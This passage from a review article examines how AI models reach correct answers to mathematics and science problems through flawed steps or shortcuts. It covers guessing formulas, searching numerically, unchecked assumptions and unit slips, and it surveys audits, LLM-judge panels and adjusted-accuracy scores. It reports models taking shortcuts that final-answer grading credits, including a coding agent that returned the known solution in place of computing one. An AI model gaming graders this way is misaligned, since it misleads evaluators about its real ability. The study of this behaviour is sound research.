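| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

The marking was difficult even for these annotators. ProcessBench used up to five annotators per solution, kept a solution only if three gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30% for lack of agreement. Among the Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of those labeled error-free but only 48% of those labeled as containing an error. The rule therefore probably removed a larger share of the faulty solutions than of the sound ones, so the true rates may be higher than those in the table.

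### Stronger models and harder problems

The models in ProcessBench were fairly weak by the standards of 2025, when developers had begun to release reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the solutions in three rounds, with a different person each time. They accepted a solution only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

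The models answered 117 of the 146 problems correctly (80.1%), and the annotators judged the reasoning sound for 58 of those 117 (49.6%). The models got 13 of the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) right, but none of the 13 derivations was sound. Sound derivations were more common among correct answers to problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad (28 of 52) and from OpenMathReasoning, a collection of solved problems that developers use for training (30 of 52). By the paper's own counts, 57.7% of the correct answers in this last group had sound reasoning, but its introduction gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions.

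Other models did considerably better. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. In one part of the project, the judges read solutions to problems from MathArena, a final-answer benchmark built from recent competitions, and checked whether each correct answer had a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

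Mang and colleagues compared models on 32 competition problems, chosen because a small model, Qwen3-4B, had found the correct answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, but only by faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates would presumably be lower on ordinary competition problems, but the ranking is still informative because all four models were given the same questions.

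In the most recent audit, which covers physics, Yeadon and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for numbered derivations for the 79 HLE questions that remained after their review, 237 derivations in total. Physicists read 174 of them, and two language models separately debated where the errors were in all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 154 derivations that reached a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained an error.

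### Whether the errors matter

Many of these errors may be harmless. People working on a hard problem also write down false things and cross them out, and a slip in a side remark doesn't weaken the main argument. If most step errors are of this kind, final-answer scoring can ignore them with little harm. Yeadon and colleagues provide the best test of this objection, because they sorted their 24 cases by the role the error played in the solution.

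| Role of the error | Derivations |
|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 |
| Numerical or algebraic, with no effect on the answer | 7 |
| Substantive, so that the argument for the answer fails | 2 |

One of the two substantive cases was about a mute on the bridge of a violin. The model had to say which parameter of a violin model the mute changes and whether a certain frequency goes up or down. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, whereas the frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

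In the other case, the question was how many eigenvalues in a certain series lie below 14. The model's solution relied on the false claim that the nonzero eigenvalues come in identical pairs, and it counted zero and one pair to get three. The two eigenvalues in that pair are actually about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was right, but the same reasoning would have given the wrong count with a threshold of 11.8.

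By this count, only 2 of the 154 correct answers, or 1.3%, were right for the wrong reasons. With so few cases, the true rate for similar questions could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 5%. Even so, the objection is largely right about these models and questions, and the 15.6% figure would badly overstate how often the models were merely lucky.

The other 22 errors may not be harmless to everyone. The eight exploratory or repaired ones probably are, at least for someone who reads to the end. But the coding doesn't indicate that the model corrected the error in the 14 derivations with a faulty side remark or a slip without effect. An engineer who took the phase of the transmitted wave from the slab solution, for example, would get it wrong. With the two substantive cases, that makes 16 of 154 derivations, or about one in ten, that would be risky to reuse for a slightly different purpose.

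Uesato and colleagues point out that a tutoring program can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers by comparing them with a key, so the faulty solutions that reach students will be the ones with correct answers. The steps matter most to students, and the remark about two days in a day would confuse them even though the answer of 12 is correct.

The objection is also much weaker for smaller models and for competition mathematics. Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws behind Qwen3-4B's correct answers into six types, and only 15 of the 131 flaws were errors that had no effect on the answer. The most common type, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In another 21 cases, the model tested a rule on a few examples and declared it true in general. Such a solution lacks a proof, so it may contain no slip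 that could be corrected in a line.

### Why the rates differ

Difficulty has the most consistent effect on how often correct answers rest on faulty steps. In ProcessBench, which used the same procedure throughout, the rate rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, had higher rates on harder sets of problems. Longer solutions explain little of the rise in ProcessBench. Error-free solutions averaged 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 7.4 on Omni-MATH, so if the chance of an error per step had stayed the same, the rate would have risen only to about 5%.

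A better explanation is that models soundly solve fewer of the hard problems, so lucky answers make up a larger share of the correct ones, as with guesses on a multiple-choice test. Suppose that faulty reasoning reaches the correct answer on one in ten of the problems that a model can't soundly solve. Faulty reasoning would then produce about 1% of the correct answers if the model soundly solves 90% of the problems, 9% if it solves half and 47% if it solves 10%.

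The same arithmetic suggests that better models will have lower rates on any given set of problems, and GPT-5's result on Mang and colleagues' 32 problems fits this. But neither a model's size nor its final-answer score predicts the rate well. Wang, Yang and colleagues found a lower rate for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters than for a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion. The Llama model more often skipped steps or made logical errors. o3 scored about as well as Gemini on final answers but far worse on proofs. Among the twelve older models in ProcessBench, none was much worse than the others.

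The standard of proof also differs between fields. Unlike a word problem about face masks, an olympiad "find all" problem requires an argument that nothing else works, and finding the answer may be the easy part. This helps explain why Guo and colleagues found 13 correct IMO answers but no sound derivation.

The definition of an error matters at least as much. Wang, Yang and colleagues discuss a problem that asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model assumed that the quadratic equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. It then checked that this quadratic stays within the limits. The answer and all the algebra are correct, but the model showed only that a total of 17 can be reached, not that it is the maximum.

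Wang, Yang and colleagues class this as a logical error. Guo and colleagues' rule would reject it too, and ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if the solution needs it. But Yeadon and colleagues' annotators did not mark a plausible claim as false just because the argument for it was incomplete, so they might well have accepted it. This difference in standards makes their 15.6% hard to compare with the much higher figures from olympiad mathematics, even apart from the difference between older and newer models.

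In other respects their definition is stricter, since they count a false statement as an error even if the model later corrects it or never uses it. Wang, Yang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer. But the error in their own cube roots example doesn't affect the answer either, so even they seem to find this line hard to draw.

The people reading the derivations make mistakes too. Tyen and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly, but their tasks needed no special knowledge. In the physics audit, the human and AI reviews agreed on whether a derivation contained an error in 79.3% of the cases that both covered. The lead author had to set the label for 16 of the 24 correct answers with faulty derivations. Yeadon and colleagues point out that the reviewers could see the reference answer, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss when the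 model's answer was right.

Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges read about a tenth of the proofs, and the pairs agreed 90.4% of the time. From this they estimate that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If judges wrongly reject sound proofs at that rate, a model whose proofs were all sound would still appear to have faulty proofs behind about 5% of its correct answers. Judges' mistakes may therefore explain some of Gemini's 8% loss, but they could explain only a small part of o3's.

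## Shortcuts that replace the derivation

A model can also reach a correct answer without writing anything false, by guessing it, searching for it or remembering it. *Beyond benchmark scores*, from the research institute Epoch AI, described this habit in 2025, after fourteen mathematicians read 29 solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini-high to problems from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. In one solution, the model made a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI called this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the 13 correct solutions, even though the problems were meant to be guessproof.

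*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), by Ren, Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba, is the fullest study of such shortcuts so far. They call taking these shortcuts "solution hacking".

### When a method counts as a shortcut

They define a hacked solution as one that reaches the correct final answer but, at an essential step, uses a method that experts would not accept as exercising the ability the problem is meant to test. They apply the definition by asking three questions.

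1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem was designed to test? Guessing an incidental value along the way doesn't count.
2. Does it bypass the ability in question, or exercise it in a different way? A method isn't a shortcut just because the reference solution uses another one.
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can therefore be acceptable in one solution and a shortcut in another. Trying possible roots of an equation is fine if the problem allows trial and the solver covers every possibility. A solver may also cite a standard theorem, but not simply assert the formula that the problem asks for.

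Ren and colleagues name five kinds of shortcut and put the rest in a sixth group, which includes quietly dropping one of the problem's conditions and solving an easier problem. The table gives each kind's share of the 682 shortcuts in their breakdown by subject.

| Shortcut | What the model does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
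| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Pattern guessing | Turns a few cases into a general rule without proof | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Writes down a plausible or remembered formula, then fits or checks it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks only that it is consistent | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
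| Other | | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

These shares are rough, because when an early version of the automatic judge and a human expert both found a shortcut in a solution, they assigned it the same category only 48% of the time.

In one problem, a model had to find a direct formula for a sequence defined in terms of itself. It listed the terms 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, found that the tenth was 16, and guessed from the pattern that the nth term is n times some constant, rounded down. It chose the golden ratio, about 1.618, because that fitted. A constant of 1.62 gives the same first 20 terms, so agreement on ten terms could not show which constant was right. The two rules first differ at the 21st term, which is 33 with the golden ratio and 34 with 1.62.

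In one case of formula guessing, the problem was to find the longest round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model wrote that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519. It gave no reason why a longer trip was impossible.

### A remembered salt and a remembered curve

In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, Tl₂SO₄, and then checked the percentage. The two thallium atoms have a combined mass of 408.8 and the sulfate ion has a mass of 96.1, so the metal makes up 408.8 parts in 504.9, or 81%. The arithmetic is correct, but the model didn't check any other salt, such as thallium carbonate, which is 87% metal, or thallium nitrate, which is 77%.

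To derive the answer, a solver would start from the percentage. If 81% of the mass is thallium, the other 19% comes to about 48 for each thallium atom. An ion with one negative charge pairs with one thallium atom, so it would have to weigh about 48. An ion with two charges pairs with two atoms, so it would have to weigh about 96. This excludes nitrate, which has one charge and weighs 62, and carbonate, which has two and weighs 60. Sulfate and hydrogen phosphate both fit, because each has two charges and weighs about 96. The percentage alone isn't enough to distinguish them, and a model that checks only the salt it remembers will miss the second candidate.

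Ren and colleagues contrast this with a sound solution to another salt problem, in which the model also tried a candidate. The model first combined the given data into an equation relating two unknown molar masses, M_A = 0.7813 M_M + 12.212. It then tried iron, with a mass of 56, as the metal, checked it against all the conditions, and used the equation to exclude the other candidates.

They put some weight on the data coming before the candidate, but excluding rivals matters more. If the model had started with thallium sulfate and then ruled out every other salt, its argument would have been just as strong.

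Their physics problem was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with a natural length of zero. A chain that can't stretch hangs in a curve called a catenary, but this rope stretches, and the solver was meant to derive its shape from the law of elasticity. The model got stuck on the tension in the rope, wrote that "given time constraints" it would recall a known fact, and answered that the curve was a parabola. It added a two-line justification and got full credit.

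The derivation it skipped is short. *Some Static Properties of Slinky* (Eskandari-asl, 2018) gives one for the toy spring, which has almost no natural length. It models the spring as a row of small equal weights joined by short springs. Each short spring pulls with a force proportional to its length, so the sideways part of the pull is proportional to the horizontal distance it covers, and the upward part to its rise. The weights stay still, so the sideways pull is the same all along the row, and every short spring covers the same horizontal distance. But each one supports one more weight than the one below it, so its rise is greater by a fixed amount. A curve whose rise grows by a fixed amount with each equal sideways step is a parabola.

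This argument would almost fit into two lines. Whether the model's two-line solution should have failed depends on what those lines established, not on whether the model recalled the curve before writing them.

### Why a step checker can miss a shortcut

ProcessBench's annotators looked for the earliest error in a solution, and a shortcut may not contain any errors. Suppose an exam question is meant to test the quadratic formula and asks for the positive solution of x² − x − 1 = 0 to two decimal places. A solver who has forgotten the formula can try values instead. At x = 1.6 the left side is −0.04, and at 1.7 it is 0.19, so the solution lies between them. At 1.615 the left side is still negative and at 1.625 it is positive, so the solution rounds to 1.62. Every step is correct, so a step checker will find nothing wrong, even though the solver has not shown that they know the formula.

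Ren and colleagues tried an automatic step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers, 109 of them shortcuts and 117 sound. It flagged errors in 93 of the shortcuts and found none in the other 16. The bigger practical problem was that it also flagged 62 of the sound solutions for small slips. By these counts, 60% of the flagged solutions were shortcuts, though the paper reports about 42%.

A checker can also look for particular shortcuts. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge to find general claims that rest on a few example values, and another to find numerical approximations where the proof doesn't allow them.

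### Taking shortcuts out of the score

Ren and colleagues began their large-scale search for shortcuts by having 21 specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The specialists found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions. The researchers had deliberately included 107 solutions that an automatic check had already flagged, so this percentage is not an estimate of how common shortcuts are.

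They used 180 of these labels to develop a detector, a panel of three models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The models receive the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and a majority decides whether the solution uses a shortcut. If one of the three wrote the solution, only the other two judge it, and both must find a shortcut. They then ran the panel on 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems from science and mathematics competitions and from HLE.

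Derivation-adjusted accuracy, calculated from the panel's verdicts, is the share of all problems answered correctly without a shortcut. Let C be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, and let H be 1 if the panel finds a shortcut and 0 if not. Accuracy is the average of C over all problems, and derivation-adjusted accuracy is the average of C × (1 − H).

GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 48.1% and an adjusted accuracy, which excludes correct answers reached by a shortcut, of 38.0%. Shortcuts therefore account for 10.1 percentage points of its accuracy, or 21% of its correct answers.

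| Model | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Credited answers reached by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of the eleven models, but after the adjustment Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranks first and Gemini second. Gemini's 8.2% is the lowest share in the study, but it may be too low. Because Gemini is on the panel, flagging one of its solutions took two votes out of two, whereas flagging one of Kimi-K3's took only two out of three.

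Weaker models took shortcuts more often, but with less success. GPT-4.1's figures imply that only about 7% of its shortcuts led to a correct answer. For Claude Opus 4.7 the share was about 43%, slightly higher than for its other solutions, so final-answer scoring did not penalize its shortcuts.

Shortcuts were also much more common on harder problems. The panel found them in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on HLE. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. The figures exaggerate the rise, because only leading models attempted the textbook problems, while the other two figures include weak models such as GPT-4.1. Counting only the strongest version in each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

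The form of the answer seems to matter too. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to HLE's mathematics questions but only 16% of those to PHYBench, which is also very hard. PHYBench asks for formulas, which are harder to find by trial and error than whole numbers. Ren and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gap, but they do not claim to have proven it.

To see whether newer models take fewer shortcuts, they compared successive versions on the same problems, using a single judge from outside each family.

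- GPT fell from 49.5% in version 5.1 to 39.1% in 5.2 and 37.0% in 5.4.
- Gemini Pro fell from 20.7% in version 2.5 to 14.9% in 3 and 13.4% in 3.1.
- Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 43.2% in 4.6 and 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

Different judges marked the three families, so their levels can't be compared. But the rise in Claude Opus 4.8 appeared with every judge the researchers tried, and the model's accuracy also fell.

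### How far to trust the counts

The panel is not very accurate. It found only 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had confirmed, and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound. Overall it agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, compared with about 65% for a detector that never flagged anything. In chemistry it did worse than such a detector, agreeing with the experts on 64.9% of solutions against 67%.

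A judge often misses a shortcut because it doesn't do the work needed to expose it. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An early version of the automatic judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

The experts' labels are uncertain too. Only one expert labelled each solution. That expert later reviewed the labels, but nobody measured how often two experts would have agreed. The experts also marked some cases as borderline.

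Ren and colleagues argue that their rates are lower bounds because the panel misses 39% of shortcuts but wrongly flags only 17% of sound solutions. When shortcuts are rare, however, false alarms can outnumber misses because there are many more sound solutions to flag. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the rate at which the two errors cancel out. A judge with false-alarm rate f and miss rate m overstates the true rate whenever that rate is below f/(f + m). For this panel, the threshold is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.39), or about 30%.

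Suppose shortcuts produced 10 of every 100 correct answers from a model. The panel would catch about 6 of those 10 and wrongly flag 17% of the other 90, or about 15. It would flag about 21% in total, the same share as for GPT-5.5.

This calculation is only a warning. The labelled sample contained unusually many suspicious solutions, so the panel probably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary ones, and it flagged only 2.2% on the textbook problems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that such corrections can be badly wrong when the sample used to measure a judge's errors doesn't match the test.

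Ren and colleagues made a different correction, for how they chose the sample. It raised their estimates for the three strongest models of the first round from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. But these figures include solutions with wrong answers and come from the earlier, single judge. The true share of credited answers that models reach by shortcuts could be higher or lower than reported.

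### What happens when shortcuts are forbidden

If a model takes a shortcut only because it is quicker, forbidding the shortcut should make the model derive the answer properly. Ren and colleagues tested this with four prompts, on 1,008 solutions by the three panel models. The ban list named the forbidden shortcuts. The necessity prompt required a proof that the answer must be right. The guardrail prompt explained how the solution would be marked, and allowed search where it was the intended method. The pre-commit prompt, the strictest, required the model to state its method in advance and label each key step as derived or guessed. All four allowed the model to say that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

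| Instructions | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Shortcuts | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Ban list | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points and adjusted accuracy by 3.4. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models mostly couldn't derive the answers they reached by shortcuts, since adjusted accuracy would otherwise have risen. Results from the three milder prompts support this, because shortcuts fell by about half while adjusted accuracy hardly changed.

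The pre-commit result is harder to interpret. By the panel's count, about 40% of the accuracy lost came from sound solutions, so the prompt also made models less likely to answer problems they could solve. A nearly flat average may also combine gains and losses that cancel out. On the mathematics competition problems, adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under the necessity prompt, which suggests that models can sometimes replace a shortcut with a derivation when the problem is not too hard for them.

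The abstentions reduced the share of wrong answers from 58.5% to 44.2% under the pre-commit prompt, a benefit that neither score measures. Someone who has to act on the answers might well prefer a model that abstains when it can't solve a problem.

In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) had an AI agent running GPT-5.2 write programs to solve equations for heat, waves and other physical processes. Benchmark makers often build such problems by choosing a solution first and then working out which conditions would produce it. If they choose sin(πx), for instance, the problem may display π² sin(πx) as the source term, and a solver can guess the answer from that term without solving the equation.

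The agent passed 1,162 of 1,450 runs, but in 125 of those its program returned the known solution instead of computing one. When Linghu and Wang told it to solve the equations numerically and not to evaluate the exact solution, it did so and passed 107 of the same 125 runs, so the shortcuts mostly reflected a choice of method, not a lack of ability. The original score of 80.1% was therefore a fairly good measure of the agent's ability, although it overstated how often the agent had computed a solution.

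### When search and recall are legitimate

Numerical calculation was the legitimate method in Linghu and Wang's study, but Ren and colleagues often count it as a shortcut. In their main mathematical example, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied sequences of nearby primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues say that this shows only that the candidate matches the product. But a whole number can be split into primes in only one way, so a matching product proves that the answer is correct. The solution seems to pass the third of their own tests.

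The remaining objection is that the model did not use the number theory the problem was meant to test. An examiner could reasonably object to that, but it is no reason to doubt the answer. The thallium solution is open to both objections, since the model skipped the chemistry and did not rule out the other salts. Derivation-adjusted accuracy removes credit in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many answers lack proper support.

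Mathematicians have long accepted search when the result is easy to check. Leonhard Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to sum to another fifth power. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026) describes how Lander and Parkin disproved this with a direct computer search, which found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the equation, and its truth doesn't depend on how they found it.

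In 2026, someone used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, shows that a short calculation is enough to verify it. But Tao also thought the formula looked like "a massive miracle" when presented without explanation, so he worked through a geometric account of why it exists. The calculation settled the question but didn't provide the understanding that mathematicians also want from a derivation.

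Some tests openly allow shortcuts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems for which programs check the proposed answer, and a few of these programs accept strong numerical evidence without a full proof. A model that finds such an answer by search meets the test's requirements.

Guessing is also a legitimate part of science. In a 1964 lecture quoted by Today in Science History, the physicist Richard Feynman said that the search for a new law begins with a guess. Physicists then work out what the guess implies and compare it with experiment. This comparison matters because it could prove the guess wrong. The thallium model's comparison could also have failed, but it was a weak test because at least one other salt would have passed.

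Recall is harder to judge, and it matters more, because formula and answer guessing make up more than two-thirds of the shortcuts in each subject. Numerical search and enumeration together account for only about 16% in mathematics and less in the other two. An engineer who needs the shape of an elastic rope could reasonably look it up, and some tests are meant to measure recall. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their audit on HLE questions about general knowledge, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions. They therefore recommend adjusted accuracy only for subjects whose questions call for a derivation, and advise auditing mixed tests such as HLE one subject at a time.

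## Assumptions, ranges of validity, units and symbols

A model can work out an answer without a shortcut or an arithmetic mistake and still fail to show that its method suits the problem. Su and colleagues name four faults that a correct number can hide:

- An unstated assumption is a choice that the problem leaves open and the solver makes without saying so.
- A missing applicability check means that the solver never shows, from the problem's own values, that a formula or approximation holds in this case.
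- A unit inconsistency is a unit that doesn't fit the number beside it, or a calculation that mixes units.
- Symbol drift is a change in a symbol's meaning or unit in the course of a derivation.

Whether these faults affect the answer depends on the numbers in the problem, so a solver using the same faulty method can get one problem right and another badly wrong.

### How many cycles must the part survive?

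Repeated loading can break a metal part at a stress it would easily bear once. Engineers estimate this stress with Basquin's law, S = A × N^b, where S is the stress that breaks the part after N load cycles, and A and b are constants for the material. Because b is negative, often around −0.1, the more cycles a part must survive, the less stress it can take.

Yeadon and colleagues dropped an HLE question about metal fatigue that needs this law. The reference answer uses 10⁷ cycles, but 10⁶ is equally standard. If such a question asks for the stress, and b is −0.1, the two choices give results that differ by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26.

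A careful engineer would write something like, "The problem gives no design life, so I assume 10⁷ cycles. For 10⁶, the allowable stress would be 26% higher." A model might just write N = 10⁷. Both get full credit if the question writer made the same choice, because stating the assumption doesn't affect the mark.

The assumptions behind a result matter to anyone who uses it. At 3,000 revolutions a minute, a valve spring in a four-stroke engine goes through 1,500 cycles a minute and reaches 10⁷ cycles in about 111 hours. A designer who didn't know the assumptions might approve a spring that breaks within months.

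With b = −0.1 in the same law, a part's life varies as the inverse tenth power of the stress, so a part under 5% more stress than intended lasts only about 61% as long. A grader that accepts any stress within 5% would therefore accept some answers that greatly overestimate the part's life.

### A pendulum that swings too far

The usual formula for a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing there and back, is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The derivation replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, in radians. This works well for small swings, but in wider swings a real pendulum takes longer than the formula predicts. To a first approximation, the true period is T multiplied by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the starting angle.

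A careful physicist would note that a pendulum released at 40° has θ₀ = 0.70 radians, so the small-angle formula gives a period about 3% too low. The model writes only the formula and its result, which is 2.006 seconds for a one-metre pendulum with g = 9.81 m/s², whatever the starting angle.

| Starting angle | True period | Error in the formula's period | Error if the formula is used to find g |
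|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.010 s | 0.2% low | 0.4% low |
| 40° | 2.069 s | 3.0% low | 6.0% low |
| 60° | 2.153 s | 6.8% low | 13.2% low |

SciBench and *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025), which tests reasoning models on physics problems, both accept answers within 5% of the reference. Under that rule, the formula passes at 40° and fails at 60°, with the boundary at about 51°. The written derivation would be the same at every angle, so the answer at 40° is marked correct despite containing the same fault.

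In the last column, the solver receives the true period and has to find g instead. Because g depends on the square of the period, the error roughly doubles. At 40°, the same approximation now gives 9.22 m/s² and fails. Whether grading catches the missing check therefore depends on which quantity the solver has to find.

All this assumes that the reference answer is accurate. If the question writer used the small-angle formula too, the key will be 2.01 seconds even at 60°, and the model's answer will match it. A solver who did the harder calculation and answered 2.15 seconds would be 7% away from the key and lose the mark.

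Engineers routinely check whether their assumptions hold. To work out how quickly a hot object cools, they often assume that its temperature is the same throughout. This is reasonable if the Biot number, hL/k, is below about 0.1, where h measures how readily heat leaves the surface, k how well the material conducts it, and L is the object's volume divided by its surface area. For a steel ball with a radius of 1 cm, typical values give a Biot number of about 0.001 in still air and about 0.3 in fast-moving water. One line of arithmetic is therefore enough to show that the assumption is reasonable in air but not in water. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) lists misuse of this assumption among the errors found in a model's solutions.

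### Two unit slips that cancel

At 273 K and 101.3 kPa, which is about atmospheric pressure, 22.4 litres of gas contain one mole. To show this, a solver uses the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the number of moles, T the temperature and R a constant, 8.314 J/(mol·K). A careful chemist first converts the pressure to 101,300 Pa and the volume to 0.0224 m³, and then calculates

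n = (101,300 × 0.0224)/(8.314 × 273) = 1.00 mol

Suppose a model writes 101.3 Pa and 22.4 m³ instead of 101.3 kPa and 22.4 L. Its pressure is 1,000 times too small and its volume 1,000 times too large. The errors cancel when the two are multiplied, so the model still gets 1.00 mol. A grader that checks only this number can't tell this solution from a correct one.

A single bad habit can cause two errors that cancel exactly, so such cancellation may be less rare than it sounds. A solver who copies each number from the problem and writes the standard SI unit after it will change kilopascals to pascals and litres to cubic metres. The original units would have given the same answer, since a kilopascal times a litre is a joule, just as a pascal times a cubic metre is.

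For the same reason, automatic dimensional analysis, which checks that the units in an equation are consistent, would not find the mistake. The units in the model's line are consistent, and the line even correctly solves another problem, about a mole of very thin gas that fills a small room. Only a comparison with the values in the question reveals the mistake.

The habit gives a wrong result when the solver needs the pressure or the volume alone. If the next step is to find the force of the gas on a piston with an area of 10 cm², the correct answer is 101.3 N, roughly the weight of 10 kg. A model using 101.3 Pa would get 0.1013 N, the weight of about 10 grams.

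### One symbol for two masses

In a hydrogen atom, the electron and proton both move around their common centre of mass. Physicists allow for this with the reduced mass, μ = mM/(m + M), where m is the mass of the lighter particle and M that of the heavier one. The binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull the pair apart, is proportional to μ.

A model might define the reduced mass μ correctly, derive the right formula, and then use the electron's mass m in place of μ in the last line. The result is too high by a fraction m/M. Su and colleagues call this silent substitution of one quantity for another "meaning drift".

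| Pair of particles | Correct binding energy | With m in place of μ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen (electron and proton) | 13.598 eV | 13.606 eV | 0.05% |
| Muonic hydrogen (muon and proton) | 2,528 eV | 2,813 eV | 11% |
| Positronium (electron and positron) | 6.80 eV | 13.61 eV | 100% |

A muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and a positron is the electron's antiparticle, with the same mass. Using the lighter particle's mass in place of the reduced mass gives an energy within a 5% tolerance whenever the other particle is at least 20 times as heavy. In hydrogen, the answer would pass even a much stricter tolerance, since both masses give an ionization energy that rounds to 13.6 eV.

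Spectroscopists can't ignore it, however. The red lines of ordinary hydrogen and deuterium, its heavier isotope, lie about 0.18 nanometres apart, whereas the two would emit light at the same wavelengths if the electron's mass were the right one to use. Harold Urey and his colleagues discovered deuterium in 1931 by looking for shifts of this kind.

The substitution is acceptable if the solver justifies it, for example by writing that the proton is 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, so μ and m are equal to within 0.05%. The numbers are the same as in the faulty solution, but the reader knows that the solver made an approximation and how accurate it is.

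The *CMPhysBench* paper (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes what may be a real case of a symbol with two meanings. The benchmark has 520 problems at up to graduate level, mostly in the physics of solids and liquids. One problem is to find the lifetime of a particle that decays into two identical lighter ones. The formula for the interaction includes a constant that sets its strength. Some physicists put a factor of ½ in front of such a term, which changes what the constant stands for. The problem's formula had no ½, but OpenAI's o3 used the rule that goes with it and got a lifetime four times too long. Its answer would have been exactly right if the formula had included the ½.

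The benchmark's instructions may have encouraged this kind of confusion, because they forbid the solver to introduce new symbols. A careful solver needs separate symbols to keep two similar quantities apart. In its solution, o3 wrote out "probability per unit time" where a physicist would normally use Γ.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

The fatigue and pendulum solutions leave out information the reader needs, while the gas and hydrogen solutions each contain a false statement. Any of the four faults can occur as either an omission or a false statement.

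| | Omission | False statement |
|---|---|---|
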